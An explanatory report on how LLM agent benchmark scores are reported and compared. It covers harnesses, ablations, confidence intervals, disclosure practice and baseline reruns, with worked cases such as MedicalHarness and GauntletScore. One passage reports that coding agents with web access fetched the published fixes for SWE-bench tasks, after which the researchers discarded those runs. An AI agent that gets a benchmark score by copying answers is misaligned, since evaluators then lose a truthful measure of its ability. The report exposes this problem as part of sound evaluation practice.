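# Absolute scores and improvement claims in evaluations of LLM systems

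## What a score shows and what an improvement claim adds

A large language model (LLM) reads and produces text. It cannot open a file, query a database or carry notes from one conversation to the next by itself, so developers add software that lets it do these things. The model and this software together form an LLM system. A system that works towards a goal over many steps is usually called an agent. A coding assistant that searches a repository, edits a file and runs the tests is one example. Developers measure these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. A benchmark result can describe a system ("this agent passes 68% of the tasks") or serve as evidence of progress ("the new memory made the agent better"). One run is enough for the description, but a claim of progress compares two runs, and its strength depends heavily on how those runs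 differ.

### Systems, harnesses and stacks

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the tool calls that the model requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the model starts, such as the system prompt and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that then runs the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reasonably drops this distinction because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats the two words as synonyms, but adds the term "evaluation harness" for the separate system that assigns the tasks, records what happens and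 grades the outcome. In this report, "harness" alone means the agent's harness.

A component is one removable part of a system, such as a memory that saves notes, a retriever that looks up documents, a library of reusable skills, or a planner. We can measure what a component adds only if the agent still works with it switched off.

The score depends on the whole stack that produces it, not just the system. The stack consists of the model version, the harness, the serving settings, the budget of steps or tokens, the task set and the grader, which is the logic that decides whether an attempt passed. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how each layer around the model can change a result. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a permissive one recovers it and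 the agent carries on. The same output therefore ends in failure under one harness and may end in success under another. Prompts also differ between harnesses. One harness examined in the paper gives the model about 200 words that fix an output format; another gives it about 2,000, with worked examples and a planning procedure.

Rankings can also depend on the grader. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports that on AgentRewardBench, a public agent benchmark, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic judge's labels for the same work put GPT-4o first. A system can also change while keeping the same name. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's tools, context and stopping rule while the model stays the same. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark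 Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describes the familiar result that two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and the reader cannot tell why.

An arm, a term from clinical trials, is one configuration in a comparison. All arms run on the same tasks.

### The absolute score

An absolute score is the mean result of running one configuration on each of n tasks, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. It applies to the whole configuration under the stated conditions and implies no comparison. Huang points out that even a claim about the model alone needs more evidence, for instance from testing several harnesses per model and several models per harness.

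The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so the outcome of a single run is partly luck. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) therefore writes μ(x) for the expected outcome of a run on task x. If an agent would solve a task 70% of the time over many runs, μ(x) is 0.7, although each run scores either 0 or 1. The absolute score estimates the average of μ(x) over the tasks.

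*New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy by the questions they cover. Benchmark accuracy is performance on only the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark is a sample. The two percentages may be the same, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

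In the running example, which is invented, a team builds an agent with a new memory module that saves notes and returns them to the model when they look relevant. The agent passes 340 of 500 tasks, an absolute score of 68.0%. An earlier agent, run with a different harness, has a published score of 61% on the same benchmark. The team believes in its memory module and wants to claim that it works.

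### The effect of a component

Let μ₁(x) be the expected outcome on task x with the component switched on, and μ₀(x) the expected outcome with the component switched off and everything else as before. The total effect of the component, which Zhang writes τ, is the average difference:

τ = average over tasks of [μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)]

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so this is the same as

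τ = (average of μ₁) − (average of μ₀)

The 68.0% estimates the first term, and the team's results provide no evidence about the second. Since a score must lie between 0 and 100%, the only arithmetic limits on the memory's effect are +68 percentage points, if the agent without it would fail every task, and −32, if the agent without it would pass them all. Both extremes are implausible, but that judgement rests on general knowledge about agents, not on the experiment. Repeating the run would make the 68.0% more precise but barely change that range. A log of how often the agent consulted its memory would not supply the second term either.

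An improvement claim needs a second arm for comparison. In Zhang's account, running both configurations on the same tasks identifies the total effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a run of Jarmak's own evaluation tool in which the plain agent beat the agent with retrieval tools, both on score and on score per dollar. A reader who saw only the tool arm's result could have credited the retrieval tools for it. This is a single anecdote, and Jarmak presents it as no more than that, but it shows that a system can get an ordinary-looking score even when one of its components does nothing or makes the results worse.

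Broader evidence shows that memory modules in particular need this check. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 memory systems with plain retrieval, which searches the raw history for relevant passages and gives them to the model. Across three models and three benchmarks, the memory systems scored lower than plain retrieval in 90 of 99 results. The paper also compares answers question by question. The net difference is the number of questions only the memory system got right minus the number only plain retrieval got right, so a small average difference can hide a good deal of help and harm. Because plain retrieval also uses the past, the 90 results don't show whether those memory systems beat an agent with no access to it. They do undermine the assumption that an elaborate memory system must be useful because effort went into building it.

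### Five claims

People who write about benchmark results make claims of at least five kinds, and each kind needs more than the one before.

| Claim | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A score | One arm under stated conditions | How any other system would do |
| A gap to a published score | One arm, and a number from somebody else's stack | Whether the systems or the stacks made the gap |
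| A difference on the same stack | Both systems, run by one team with the same model, harness, budget and grader | Which part of the better system made the difference |
| The effect of one component | The full system, and the same system with only that component off | How the component produces its effect |
| The way the component works | Further arms that tell rival explanations apart | Whether the explanation holds for other systems and tasks |

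It is easy to slide from the gap to the component. In the running example the gap is 7 points. Write m for the score that the new agent would get with its memory off. Then

68.0 − 61 = (68.0 − m) + (m − 61)

The first bracket is the effect of the memory, and the second is the effect of all other differences between the two agents and between their tests. The memory accounts for the whole gap if m is 61 and for none of it if m is 68. If m is 72, the memory lowers the agent's score by 4 points, even though the new agent still leads by 7. The team has not measured m, so it cannot tell which of these is the case.

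Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 22 of the reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and in 8 the developers reran the rival models under one setup. The reports contained 73 claims for a new architecture or training method. For 19 of these, the developers tested with and without the new part, keeping model size, data and training tokens the same. For another 20 they gave a comparison in which other things also changed, and for 34 they gave no comparison. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim may still be true. Language models did the coding and no human has yet checked it, so the exact counts may change. The claims also concern parts of models rather than parts of harnesses, but the logic of attribution is the same, and there is no obvious reason to expect harness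 builders to be stricter.

Some claims about a component do rest on a comparison. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to a file-based memory improved the model's play in Slay the Spire, a card game, three times more than it improved the play of the older Claude Opus 4.8. This claim compares two effects, so it needs four arms, with each model tested with and without the memory. Those arms would show how much the memory helped each model in that game, but not what the newer model did with its notes that the older one did not.

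That last question belongs to the fifth kind of claim, and a measured effect does not settle it. Zhang gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's prompt lists short descriptions of the available skills. Reading the descriptions helps on every task, but the full skills are useless when the agent loads them. Switching the library on would really raise the score, but the obvious explanation, that the agent loads skills and follows them, would be false. Adding an arm with only the descriptions would expose the mistake.

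Explanations can also fail when a part gets better at its own job but the system does not benefit. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) studied an agent that allocates investments in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model, but it is built from modules, as LLM systems are. The module that generates scenarios of future returns was losing most of the difference between good times and crises. A repair made that difference come through far more strongly, even too strongly. The agent's risk-adjusted return changed by a measured +0.075 ± 0.174, which is compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm. Alzahrani therefore treats measuring performance, verifying that a change helped and diagnosing where value was lost as separate activities, and holds that an overall score mainly serves the first.

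### Whether to deploy and what to credit

Comparisons between complete systems are still legitimate. Someone choosing an agent wants to know which one does better on the work at hand and what it costs. If they will use the whole system, they don't need to know whether the memory, the prompt or the model earned the points. A researcher who wants to build the same memory into a different agent mainly needs to know how much the memory contributed. Türkoğlu distinguishes the user of a model from the researcher deciding which idea to build on, and Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish asking which product performs best end to end from asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness. The problem arises when a paper presents the result of a whole-system comparison as a measure of what one component contributed.

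How much a component adds does not settle whether the system, or even the component, is worth using. A system whose memory adds nothing may still deserve deployment because the rest of it is excellent. Even if the memory adds several points, it may not be worth including when a cheaper method adds as many. Jarmak therefore asks for two tests: removing the component to see what it causes, and running simple alternatives, such as a direct call to the model or a single retry, to see whether the elaborate system is worth its cost. The monograph cites a 2024 re-evaluation by Kapoor and colleagues in which simply retrying could match more elaborate agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, at a fraction of the cost. Jarmak rightly cautions that this may not carry over to work on large codebases.

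A memory module changes both the information an agent has and the amount of computation it uses, which also complicates the component question. Zhang advises evaluators to decide first which question they are asking. If the question is whether to switch the module on, overhead included, then the extra computation is part of what the module does, and the comparison with and without the module needs no correction. If the question is how best to use a fixed compute budget, the evaluator has to set a cap in advance and say how each arm may use it. The two questions can have different answers. In a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, which Zhang reviews, the gains from added modules often vanished once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10 and received a trimmed description of each page. This is a reason to doubt that the modules used the budget efficiently, but it does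 not show that the original comparisons, which tested the modules with their overhead, were wrong.

The team in the running example could be asking any of these questions. It has 340 passes out of 500, an earlier result of 61% from another harness, and no run with the memory switched off. Which claims does this evidence support?

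## Reporting an absolute score when there is no baseline

The team in the running example can claim that one configuration, run once on each of 500 tasks, passed 340 of them. Since the team has no second configuration for comparison, the report's value depends on how fully it describes the configuration it tested and how well it states the uncertainty.

### What to disclose

The nearest thing to an official checklist is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a ten-member group that includes the United States, the European Union and Japan. It asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact revision of the code and all settings, and to keep complete logs. Agents fall outside its formal scope, although it notes that its practices apply to many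 agent evaluations too. It builds on a draft that does cover agents, which the US standards institute presented in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as preliminary and voluntary. For an agent with one arm, the list comes to roughly this:

| Item | What to state | Entry for the running example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, sampling settings, reasoning effort | Dated release from the developer's own service, default sampling, high effort |
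| Harness | Version or code revision, prompts, tools, changed defaults, network access | Revision 4f2a91c, memory on, no internet access |
| Budget | Limits on steps, tokens and time, and what happens to attempts that reach them | 100 steps and one hour; the grader marks whatever exists by then |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, subset, environment, tasks used for tuning | All 500 tasks; tuning on 60 others |
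| Runs | Attempts per task, and the rule that combines them | One attempt per task |
| Grader | Version, any judge model and its prompt, where it looks for the answer | The benchmark's own tests |
| Excluded trials | Number, reason, effect on the denominator | None; 4 crashed attempts count as fails |
| Cost | Tokens, money, time | $410, or $0.82 per task |

A version number alone does not describe a harness. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks and listed every default they changed. The default output length limit in one harness, OpenClaw, cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 calculation tasks, so they raised it. Another, ZeroClaw, dropped its list of tools after about 11 rounds by default, so they raised that limit to 200. Anyone who installed the same versions and kept the defaults would be testing different agents. *Stop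 Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a standard "Harness Card" for reporting such details, on the grounds that a score without them omits part of the experimental condition.

A report should describe the grader with the same care, especially when the grader is a language model. *BudgetBench* (2026), a test of memory strategies, records the exact judge model, the evaluator version and the label for each item, because changing the judge can move scores by more than the effect under study. Cost is easier to record but is often missing. Even AgentBench, the agent benchmark with the best disclosure in Ghaderi's audit, reported the number of model calls but not tokens or dollars. It also did not identify the exact software environment in which the agents worked.

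Evaluators differ in how they treat lost trials. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of three coding harnesses, removed trials spoiled by infrastructure faults but graded trials that ran out of steps or time. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agent memory, counted unscored questions as failures on two benchmarks. Either rule is defensible, but the reader has to know which one applies. If 20 of the team's attempts had crashed instead of 4, counting them as failures would give 340/500, or 68.0%, and dropping them would give 340/480, or 70.8%. Evaluators sometimes leave out whole tasks, too. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini.

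### The interval and the scale

For a single run marked pass or fail, the standard error depends on the pass rate p and the number of tasks n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.68 × 0.32/500) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, which gives 63.9% to 72.1%.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as independent random draws from a larger population of similar tasks, so the interval is for generalized accuracy, the expected score across that population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* endorses the simple formula for that purpose, but finds that it gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, the expected score on these 500 tasks alone. The formula counts differences in difficulty between tasks as uncertainty, but they add none when the tasks are fixed.

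Suppose, for example, that the agent always passes 300 of the tasks, always fails 100, and passes each of the remaining 100 on 40% of attempts. Its expected score is 68%. Only the last 100 tasks can change between runs, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6)/500, or about 1.0 point, and the interval shrinks to 66.1–69.9. If the agent instead had a 68% chance on every task, the full 2.1-point standard error would come from variation between runs. The team cannot distinguish these cases with one attempt per task, so it should give the wider interval and state that it refers to tasks like these. In the first case, even unlimited reruns of the same tasks would only cut the standard error for generalized accuracy from 2.1 points to 1.8, because the rest comes from having only 500 tasks.

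The interval leaves out errors that push all the results in the same direction. For example, the score will be too high if the grader is lenient or the model saw the answers in training, and adding tasks then only narrows the interval around the wrong number. If many tasks come from the same codebase, the agent may pass or fail them together, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The interval also does not cover what the score would be with another harness or with the memory off.

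Readers also need to know what counts as a low or a high score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each, guessing scores 25% on average. On open-ended tasks, it scores close to zero. The highest possible score can be below 100% because some tasks are impossible to pass. Liu and Han found two tasks whose tests timed out in most configurations. If 10 of the team's 500 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98%. Beating chance is a weak achievement in any case, since an agent with no memory scored from 0.71% to 80.43% across the performance benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used.

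### Choices that move a lone score

In one part of MedicalHarness, agents answer 23 memory questions about patient histories that are too long for the model to read at once. They are supposed to write each answer to a file, but sometimes they give it only in their closing message. Wang and colleagues accepted these answers, which made up 17% of all answers to the memory questions. They calculated that if only the file counted, the scores of one model, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, would fall from 0.55–0.71 across the five harnesses to 0.20–0.43, and some rankings of the harnesses would change.

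The agents do the same work under both rules. A hospital whose software reads the file should prefer the strict rule, while a researcher who wants to know whether the agent can find a fact in a long record should prefer the lenient one. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the score together with the answer rate, which is the share of attempts that end with any answer.

Network access can change what a benchmark measures. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so the real fixes are on GitHub. Liu and Han gave agents web access in their early runs and later searched the tool-call records for signs of copying. Agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials, compared with 4 of 445 for agents running Claude models. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of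 those that never used the network. The 25-point gap does not measure the effect of copying, since agents may have searched on different tasks from the ones they solved alone. But the scores no longer measured only bug-fixing, and Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from web-enabled runs. They then blocked access at the network level instead of relying on the prompt, as they had before.

A reader who saw only those pass rates would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A sentence about network access would at least have raised the question. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, reports that its agents could use the internet.

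The choice of rule for combining attempts can also add many points to the score. Under "pass@5", a task counts as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. The agent that always passes 300 tasks, always fails 100 and passes the others 40% of the time has an expected score of 68.0% on a single attempt and 78.4% under pass@5.

Other choices make less difference. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of the output), average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range. With 198 questions and a score of 77%, the standard error is 3.0 points.

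### GauntletScore

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), published in November, is a careful report with too strong a title. It describes a system that checks whether a source document supports a claim. The system puts questions to three commercial models, called readers, and combines their answers by a fixed rule. The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim, or decides by coin flip, scores 50. The headline score is the unweighted average over the datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

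GauntletScore reached 79.51, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. Much of the reporting is exemplary. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, froze it before the test and ran the test once. They disclose that the system refused 7 claims, which they scored as "not supported". They also released its verdict on every claim, so outsiders can check the score. But outsiders cannot rerun the system, because Hobbs and Hinson do not name the readers or publish the prompts, thresholds or spending.

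The title states that GauntletScore "Matches the Best Published Checkers". A model called nimble-v4-max had the highest average on the public leaderboard, 79.45. Hobbs and Hinson call the two systems statistically indistinguishable because GauntletScore's interval contains that number. But this treats nimble-v4-max's score as exact, when it too comes from a finite sample of claims. The leaderboard publishes no intervals, but if both scores had the same standard error and their errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −1.4 to +1.5 points. Comparing the two systems claim by claim would probably narrow this interval, but it requires nimble-v4-max's individual verdicts.

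Their test is also very easy to pass, because the top five published systems are within one point of each other. GauntletScore's interval also contains the averages of the second, third and fourth systems (79.0, 78.7 and 78.7), so by this standard it matches all of the top four. The interval's lower end is almost exactly the fifth system's average (78.5). To show that two systems perform equally well, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it.

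The near-tie depends heavily on one small dataset, AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore scored 76.45 and nimble-v4-max 67.6. Over the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max has the higher average, 80.6 to 79.8. AggreFact-CNN contains 57 unsupported claims, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them. If it had caught one fewer, its headline score would have dropped by 0.08 points, more than its 0.06-point lead. Hobbs and Hinson themselves warn that small gaps on this benchmark are not meaningful.

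"Matches" is therefore a fair description of the two scores but too strong for the two checkers. A better sentence would be: "GauntletScore scored 79.51 (95% interval 78.47 to 80.53) in one run; the highest published average was 79.45, with no interval." There is stronger evidence for the comparison with the system's own readers, which judged the same claims. GauntletScore beat one reader by 1.66 points (interval 0.80 to 2.53) and another by 2.17 (1.29 to 3.06). It led the third by 0.37 points (−0.66 to +1.37) on a sample of 2,992 claims, so it is unclear whether the full system is more accurate than that reader alone.

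### Uses of a lone score

A single score can show whether a system meets a fixed requirement. If a buyer asks for 60% on tasks of this kind, the system in our running example qualifies, because the whole interval lies above 60. If the buyer asks for 65%, the result is promising but inconclusive. The buyer should set the required score before seeing the result. The budget, tools and network access in the test should resemble those in actual use.

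A well-documented score can also serve as a reference for later work, particularly if the evaluator releases the result for each task. It doesn't have to be comparable with scores published elsewhere. Goel and colleagues wrote their own judge prompts and used only parts of some benchmarks, so they warn against comparing their scores directly with public leaderboards. Anyone who uses the same framework and settings can still compare their own results with these scores, though each score comes from a single run.

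The common mistake is to report such a score under the model's name alone. *BioAgent Bench* avoids this by presenting its results as the combined performance of a model and its harness. Wang and colleagues also call an agent's score "a property of a model–harness pair". Even this leaves out the rest of the stack, including the grading rule that mattered so much in their file-only calculation. It is safer to name both the configuration and the conditions. The team could write the following, which mentions memory only as one of the settings: "With memory on and no internet access, harness revision 4f2a91c and the model version listed above passed 340 of 500 tasks in one run under the benchmark's own tests (68.0%, 95% interval 63.9 to 72.1)."

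## Comparing with published scores from a different stack

The team's agent scored 68.0%, and the earlier agent's published score is 61%. Such borrowed comparisons are common, as Türkoğlu found, but the 7-point gap here lies between two agents on two stacks. Write S(agent, stack) for the score of an agent on a stack. Then

S(new, ours) − S(earlier, theirs) = [S(new, ours) − S(earlier, ours)] + [S(earlier, ours) − S(earlier, theirs)]

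The first bracket compares the two agents on the team's stack. The second is how much the earlier agent's score would change by moving to that stack, which doesn't depend on the new agent. If the earlier evaluation used an older model or a tighter step limit, the second bracket is probably positive, and the subtraction overstates the new agent's advantage. To separate the two brackets, the team has to run the earlier agent itself.

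### How far a stack can move a score

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, under a standard scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the spread of the six leading models under SEAL, which scored from 41.0% to 45.9%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* takes both Opus 4.5 scores second-hand from a leaderboard kept by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and the two runs may have differed in more than the harness.

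*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19.4-point gap on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between the best and worst harnesses for one fixed model. The gap between Claude models in one fixed harness was 22.8 points. Both gaps are between extremes, which grow as people submit more entries, so a typical change of harness will matter less. Still, they show that a 7-point gap between two stacks can arise without a better agent.

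Adding a fixed number of points can't convert a score from one harness to another, because the effect of changing harness varies by model. In the leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues analysed, replacing mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, with the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for a stronger model. In MedicalHarness, Wang and colleagues found that moving from ZeroClaw to Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on questions about long patient histories from 0.36 to 0.80, but raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's only from 0.67 to 0.86.

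Some of these gaps come from how the model and the harness interact. Wang and colleagues built a test harness that could hide its tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6 would find a tool by searching and then call it by name, but the harness rejected any call not made through a special wrapper. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on calculation tasks. The score stayed the same, but token use tripled. In Hermes, a harness that people actually use, switching off the tool search raised the same model's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 browser tasks. Two teams could therefore publish scores of 17% and 50% for the same model, harness and tasks because they chose a different value for one setting.

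Often the harness mainly affects whether the agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues compared scores on the calculation and patient-history tasks using only the questions that an agent answered under all five harnesses. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, these scores differed by 2 to 6 points across harnesses, while answer rates differed by as much as 54 points.

Resource limits and hardware also affect scores. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that lifting the memory and time limits of Terminal-Bench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. The speed of the model server and the number of tasks sharing a machine had effects of similar size. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same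 models on five computing clusters. One model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, shifted by up to 8 points, which is between two and three problems.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Wang and colleagues tested each pairing of model and harness three times, which let them divide up the variation in scores. For model m, harness h and run s, they write the average score over a set of tasks as

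y(m,h,s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,s)

μ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is the average for model m minus μ, and the harness effect β(h) is the same for harness h. The interaction γ(m,h) is what remains of the average for a model-harness pair after subtracting μ and these two effects, so it is large when a harness suits some models better than others. ε(m,h,s) is the score of a single run minus its pair's average.

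Every model ran in every harness equally often, so when one squares the deviations from μ and sums them, the cross terms cancel:

total = model + harness + interaction + reruns

Each word on the right stands for the sum of squares of one term over all the runs. Dividing each sum by the total gives that term's share of the variance. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the shares are 57.5% for the model, 12.4% for the harness, 11.9% for the interaction and 18.2% for reruns. The shares vary widely by task. The harness and the interaction together account for 40% on the patient-history questions, and reruns alone account for 40% on the data workflows, where nearly every attempt failed.

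*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a grid in which scores varied more across harnesses than across models. The variance across harnesses, computed for each model and averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models, computed for each harness and averaged over the harnesses. In MedicalHarness, by contrast, scores varied more across models, and the same ratio ran from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the kind of task.

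The two results are compatible because the grids contain different things. The 7.8 comes from three models and three settings of one harness, ranging from bare to fully equipped. The experimenters picked models with similar standing on a coding leaderboard, so the choice of model could not account for much variance. Applying the four-part split to the nine average scores in that grid, without reruns, attributes 87.6% of the variance to the harness, 9.5% to the interaction and 2.9% to the model. The grid is also small, with 100 tasks and two runs per pair. Within one harness the models differed by 2.5 to 5 points, or 5 to 10 passes out of 200, so some of the six reported changes of ranking may be luck.

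The ratio also depends on which models are included within a single study. On the patient-history questions in MedicalHarness, it is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three main ones. There is no general rule for whether the model or the harness matters more. Anyone comparing with a published score needs the difference between two particular stacks, which can't be determined from an average over other people's models and harnesses. A large harness share also doesn't mean that any one harness is better. In MedicalHarness, the winner's lead over the runner-up was distinguishable from zero in only 2 of 20 cases.

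### Rerunning the earlier system

A same-stack reproduction replaces the borrowed score with one the team has measured. The team first has to decide which parts belong to the rival system and which to the stack. If the rival is a memory or retriever, it can go into the team's own harness, with everything else held fixed. If the rival is a complete coding agent whose selling point is its harness, replacing that harness would remove what is being compared, so the team can match only the model, budget, tasks and grader. In the running example, the earlier agent's distinctive parts are its prompts and planning routine, so the team can install them in its own harness.

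Before moving anything, the team should run the earlier agent in its original setup and check whether it reproduces the published score. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this check. Myovox turns electrical signals from a speaker's facial muscles into text. It is not an agent, but Madishetty measured each change separately, which few papers do. The earlier system had a published word error rate (roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong) of 51.17%. When Madishetty ran the public release, the rate was about 75%.

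The release lacked several settings for turning the system's predictions of individual sounds into words. The most important was a penalty on the "blank" symbol, which marks moments with no new sound. The model predicted blanks far too often, and raising the penalty from 0 to 2 cut the error rate on 200 validation sentences from 77.6% to 60.6%. With all the repairs, the old system had an error rate of 40.63% on the test set. A new acoustic model lowered this to 26.14%. Combining two such models and using a language model to choose among candidate sentences lowered it to 18.53%.

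The size of the improvement therefore depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the old system | Error rate | Apparent gain of the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, run as it stands | about 75% | about 56 points |
| Published score | 51.17% | 32.6 points |
| Repaired rerun | 40.63% | 22.1 points |

Repairing the old system accounts for 10.5 of the 32.6 points between the published score and the final system's score. Rerunning the old system without repairs would have given a worse baseline than the published score.

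Madishetty argues that the repaired system is a faithful copy because its phone error rate, the percentage of individual speech sounds it gets wrong, is 39.0%, close to the published 38.2%. This measure involves no dictionary or language model, so decoder settings can't affect it. The evidence is good but has two weaknesses. The 51.17% result was never reproduced, and the settings behind it remain unknown. One of the repairs also selected a different training checkpoint, which lowered the phone error rate from 42.9% to 39.0%. Decoder settings therefore account for most of the 10.5 points, but perhaps not all of them.

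Gupta and colleagues built one harness, ran each model on each benchmark five times, and compared the results with 66 published scores. The published score fell within the 95% interval around their own in 44 cases, below it in 17, and above it in 5. Their headline figure, 61 of 66 reproduced or exceeded, combines the 44 scores within the interval and the 17 below it.

Exceeding a published score is different from recovering it. In those 17 cases, someone who built a new agent on this harness and subtracted the published score would have counted the existing difference as part of the agent's improvement. Four of the 5 shortfalls were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public task containers expose later versions of the code. Gupta and colleagues found that this leak can raise scores by up to 6.9%, so the published scores may be too high. Their test is also lenient on small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench-2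 has 89 tasks, and with five runs of each, the interval extends about 4.6 points to either side of a score near 50%, if the attempts are independent. A team that wants to claim recovery should set a tolerance in advance, say 3 points, and run enough attempts to tell whether its score falls within it.

Both systems then need the same amount of tuning, though their best settings will usually differ. In Myovox, the best weight for the acoustic evidence was 1.0 with the old model and 0.25 with the new one. Gupta and colleagues found that telling Claude models to aim for a large number of tool calls helped them, while the same instruction led Gemini and Grok models to make empty calls until they reached the number. Grok did better when the harness displayed files without line numbers. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model and then keeping them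 fixed across benchmarks.

The team can put equal effort into tuning both agents. It tuned its own agent on 60 tasks outside the benchmark, so it should tune the earlier agent on the same 60 tasks and try the same number of configurations. The team will still know its own agent better, but it can reduce that advantage by sending its configuration of the earlier agent to that agent's developers before the test run and saying in the report whether they replied.

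Suppose the team does all this, with the following results:

| Run | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, as published | not stated | 61% |
| Earlier agent, original setup, rerun by the team | 304 of 500 | 60.8% |
| Earlier agent, team's stack | 332 of 500 | 66.4% |
| New agent, team's stack | 340 of 500 | 68.0% |

The second row shows that the team can operate the earlier agent properly. The two brackets now have values:

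68.0 − 61 = (68.0 − 66.4) + (66.4 − 61) = 1.6 + 5.4

More than three quarters of the gap came from the stack. The remaining 1.6 points amount to 8 tasks, few enough that the difference might disappear in another run. It also can't be attributed to the memory alone, because the two agents differ in their prompts and planning too.

The report should give both the published 61% and the 66.4% from the rerun. Otherwise, readers who know the published score would wonder where the 66.4% came from. A rerun that scored below the published figure would deserve suspicion, and readers need the published score to notice the shortfall.

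### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

A team that runs both arms itself can still get the baseline wrong. In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on training language models by reinforcement learning. In the best-known version of this method, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The papers claimed large gains in reasoning, some of them from a single training example, the model's confidence in its own answers, or random rewards. They found that in most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below the score reported by its developer or a standardised evaluation.

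The most striking of the seven came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, the disputed score before training was 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in other evaluations.

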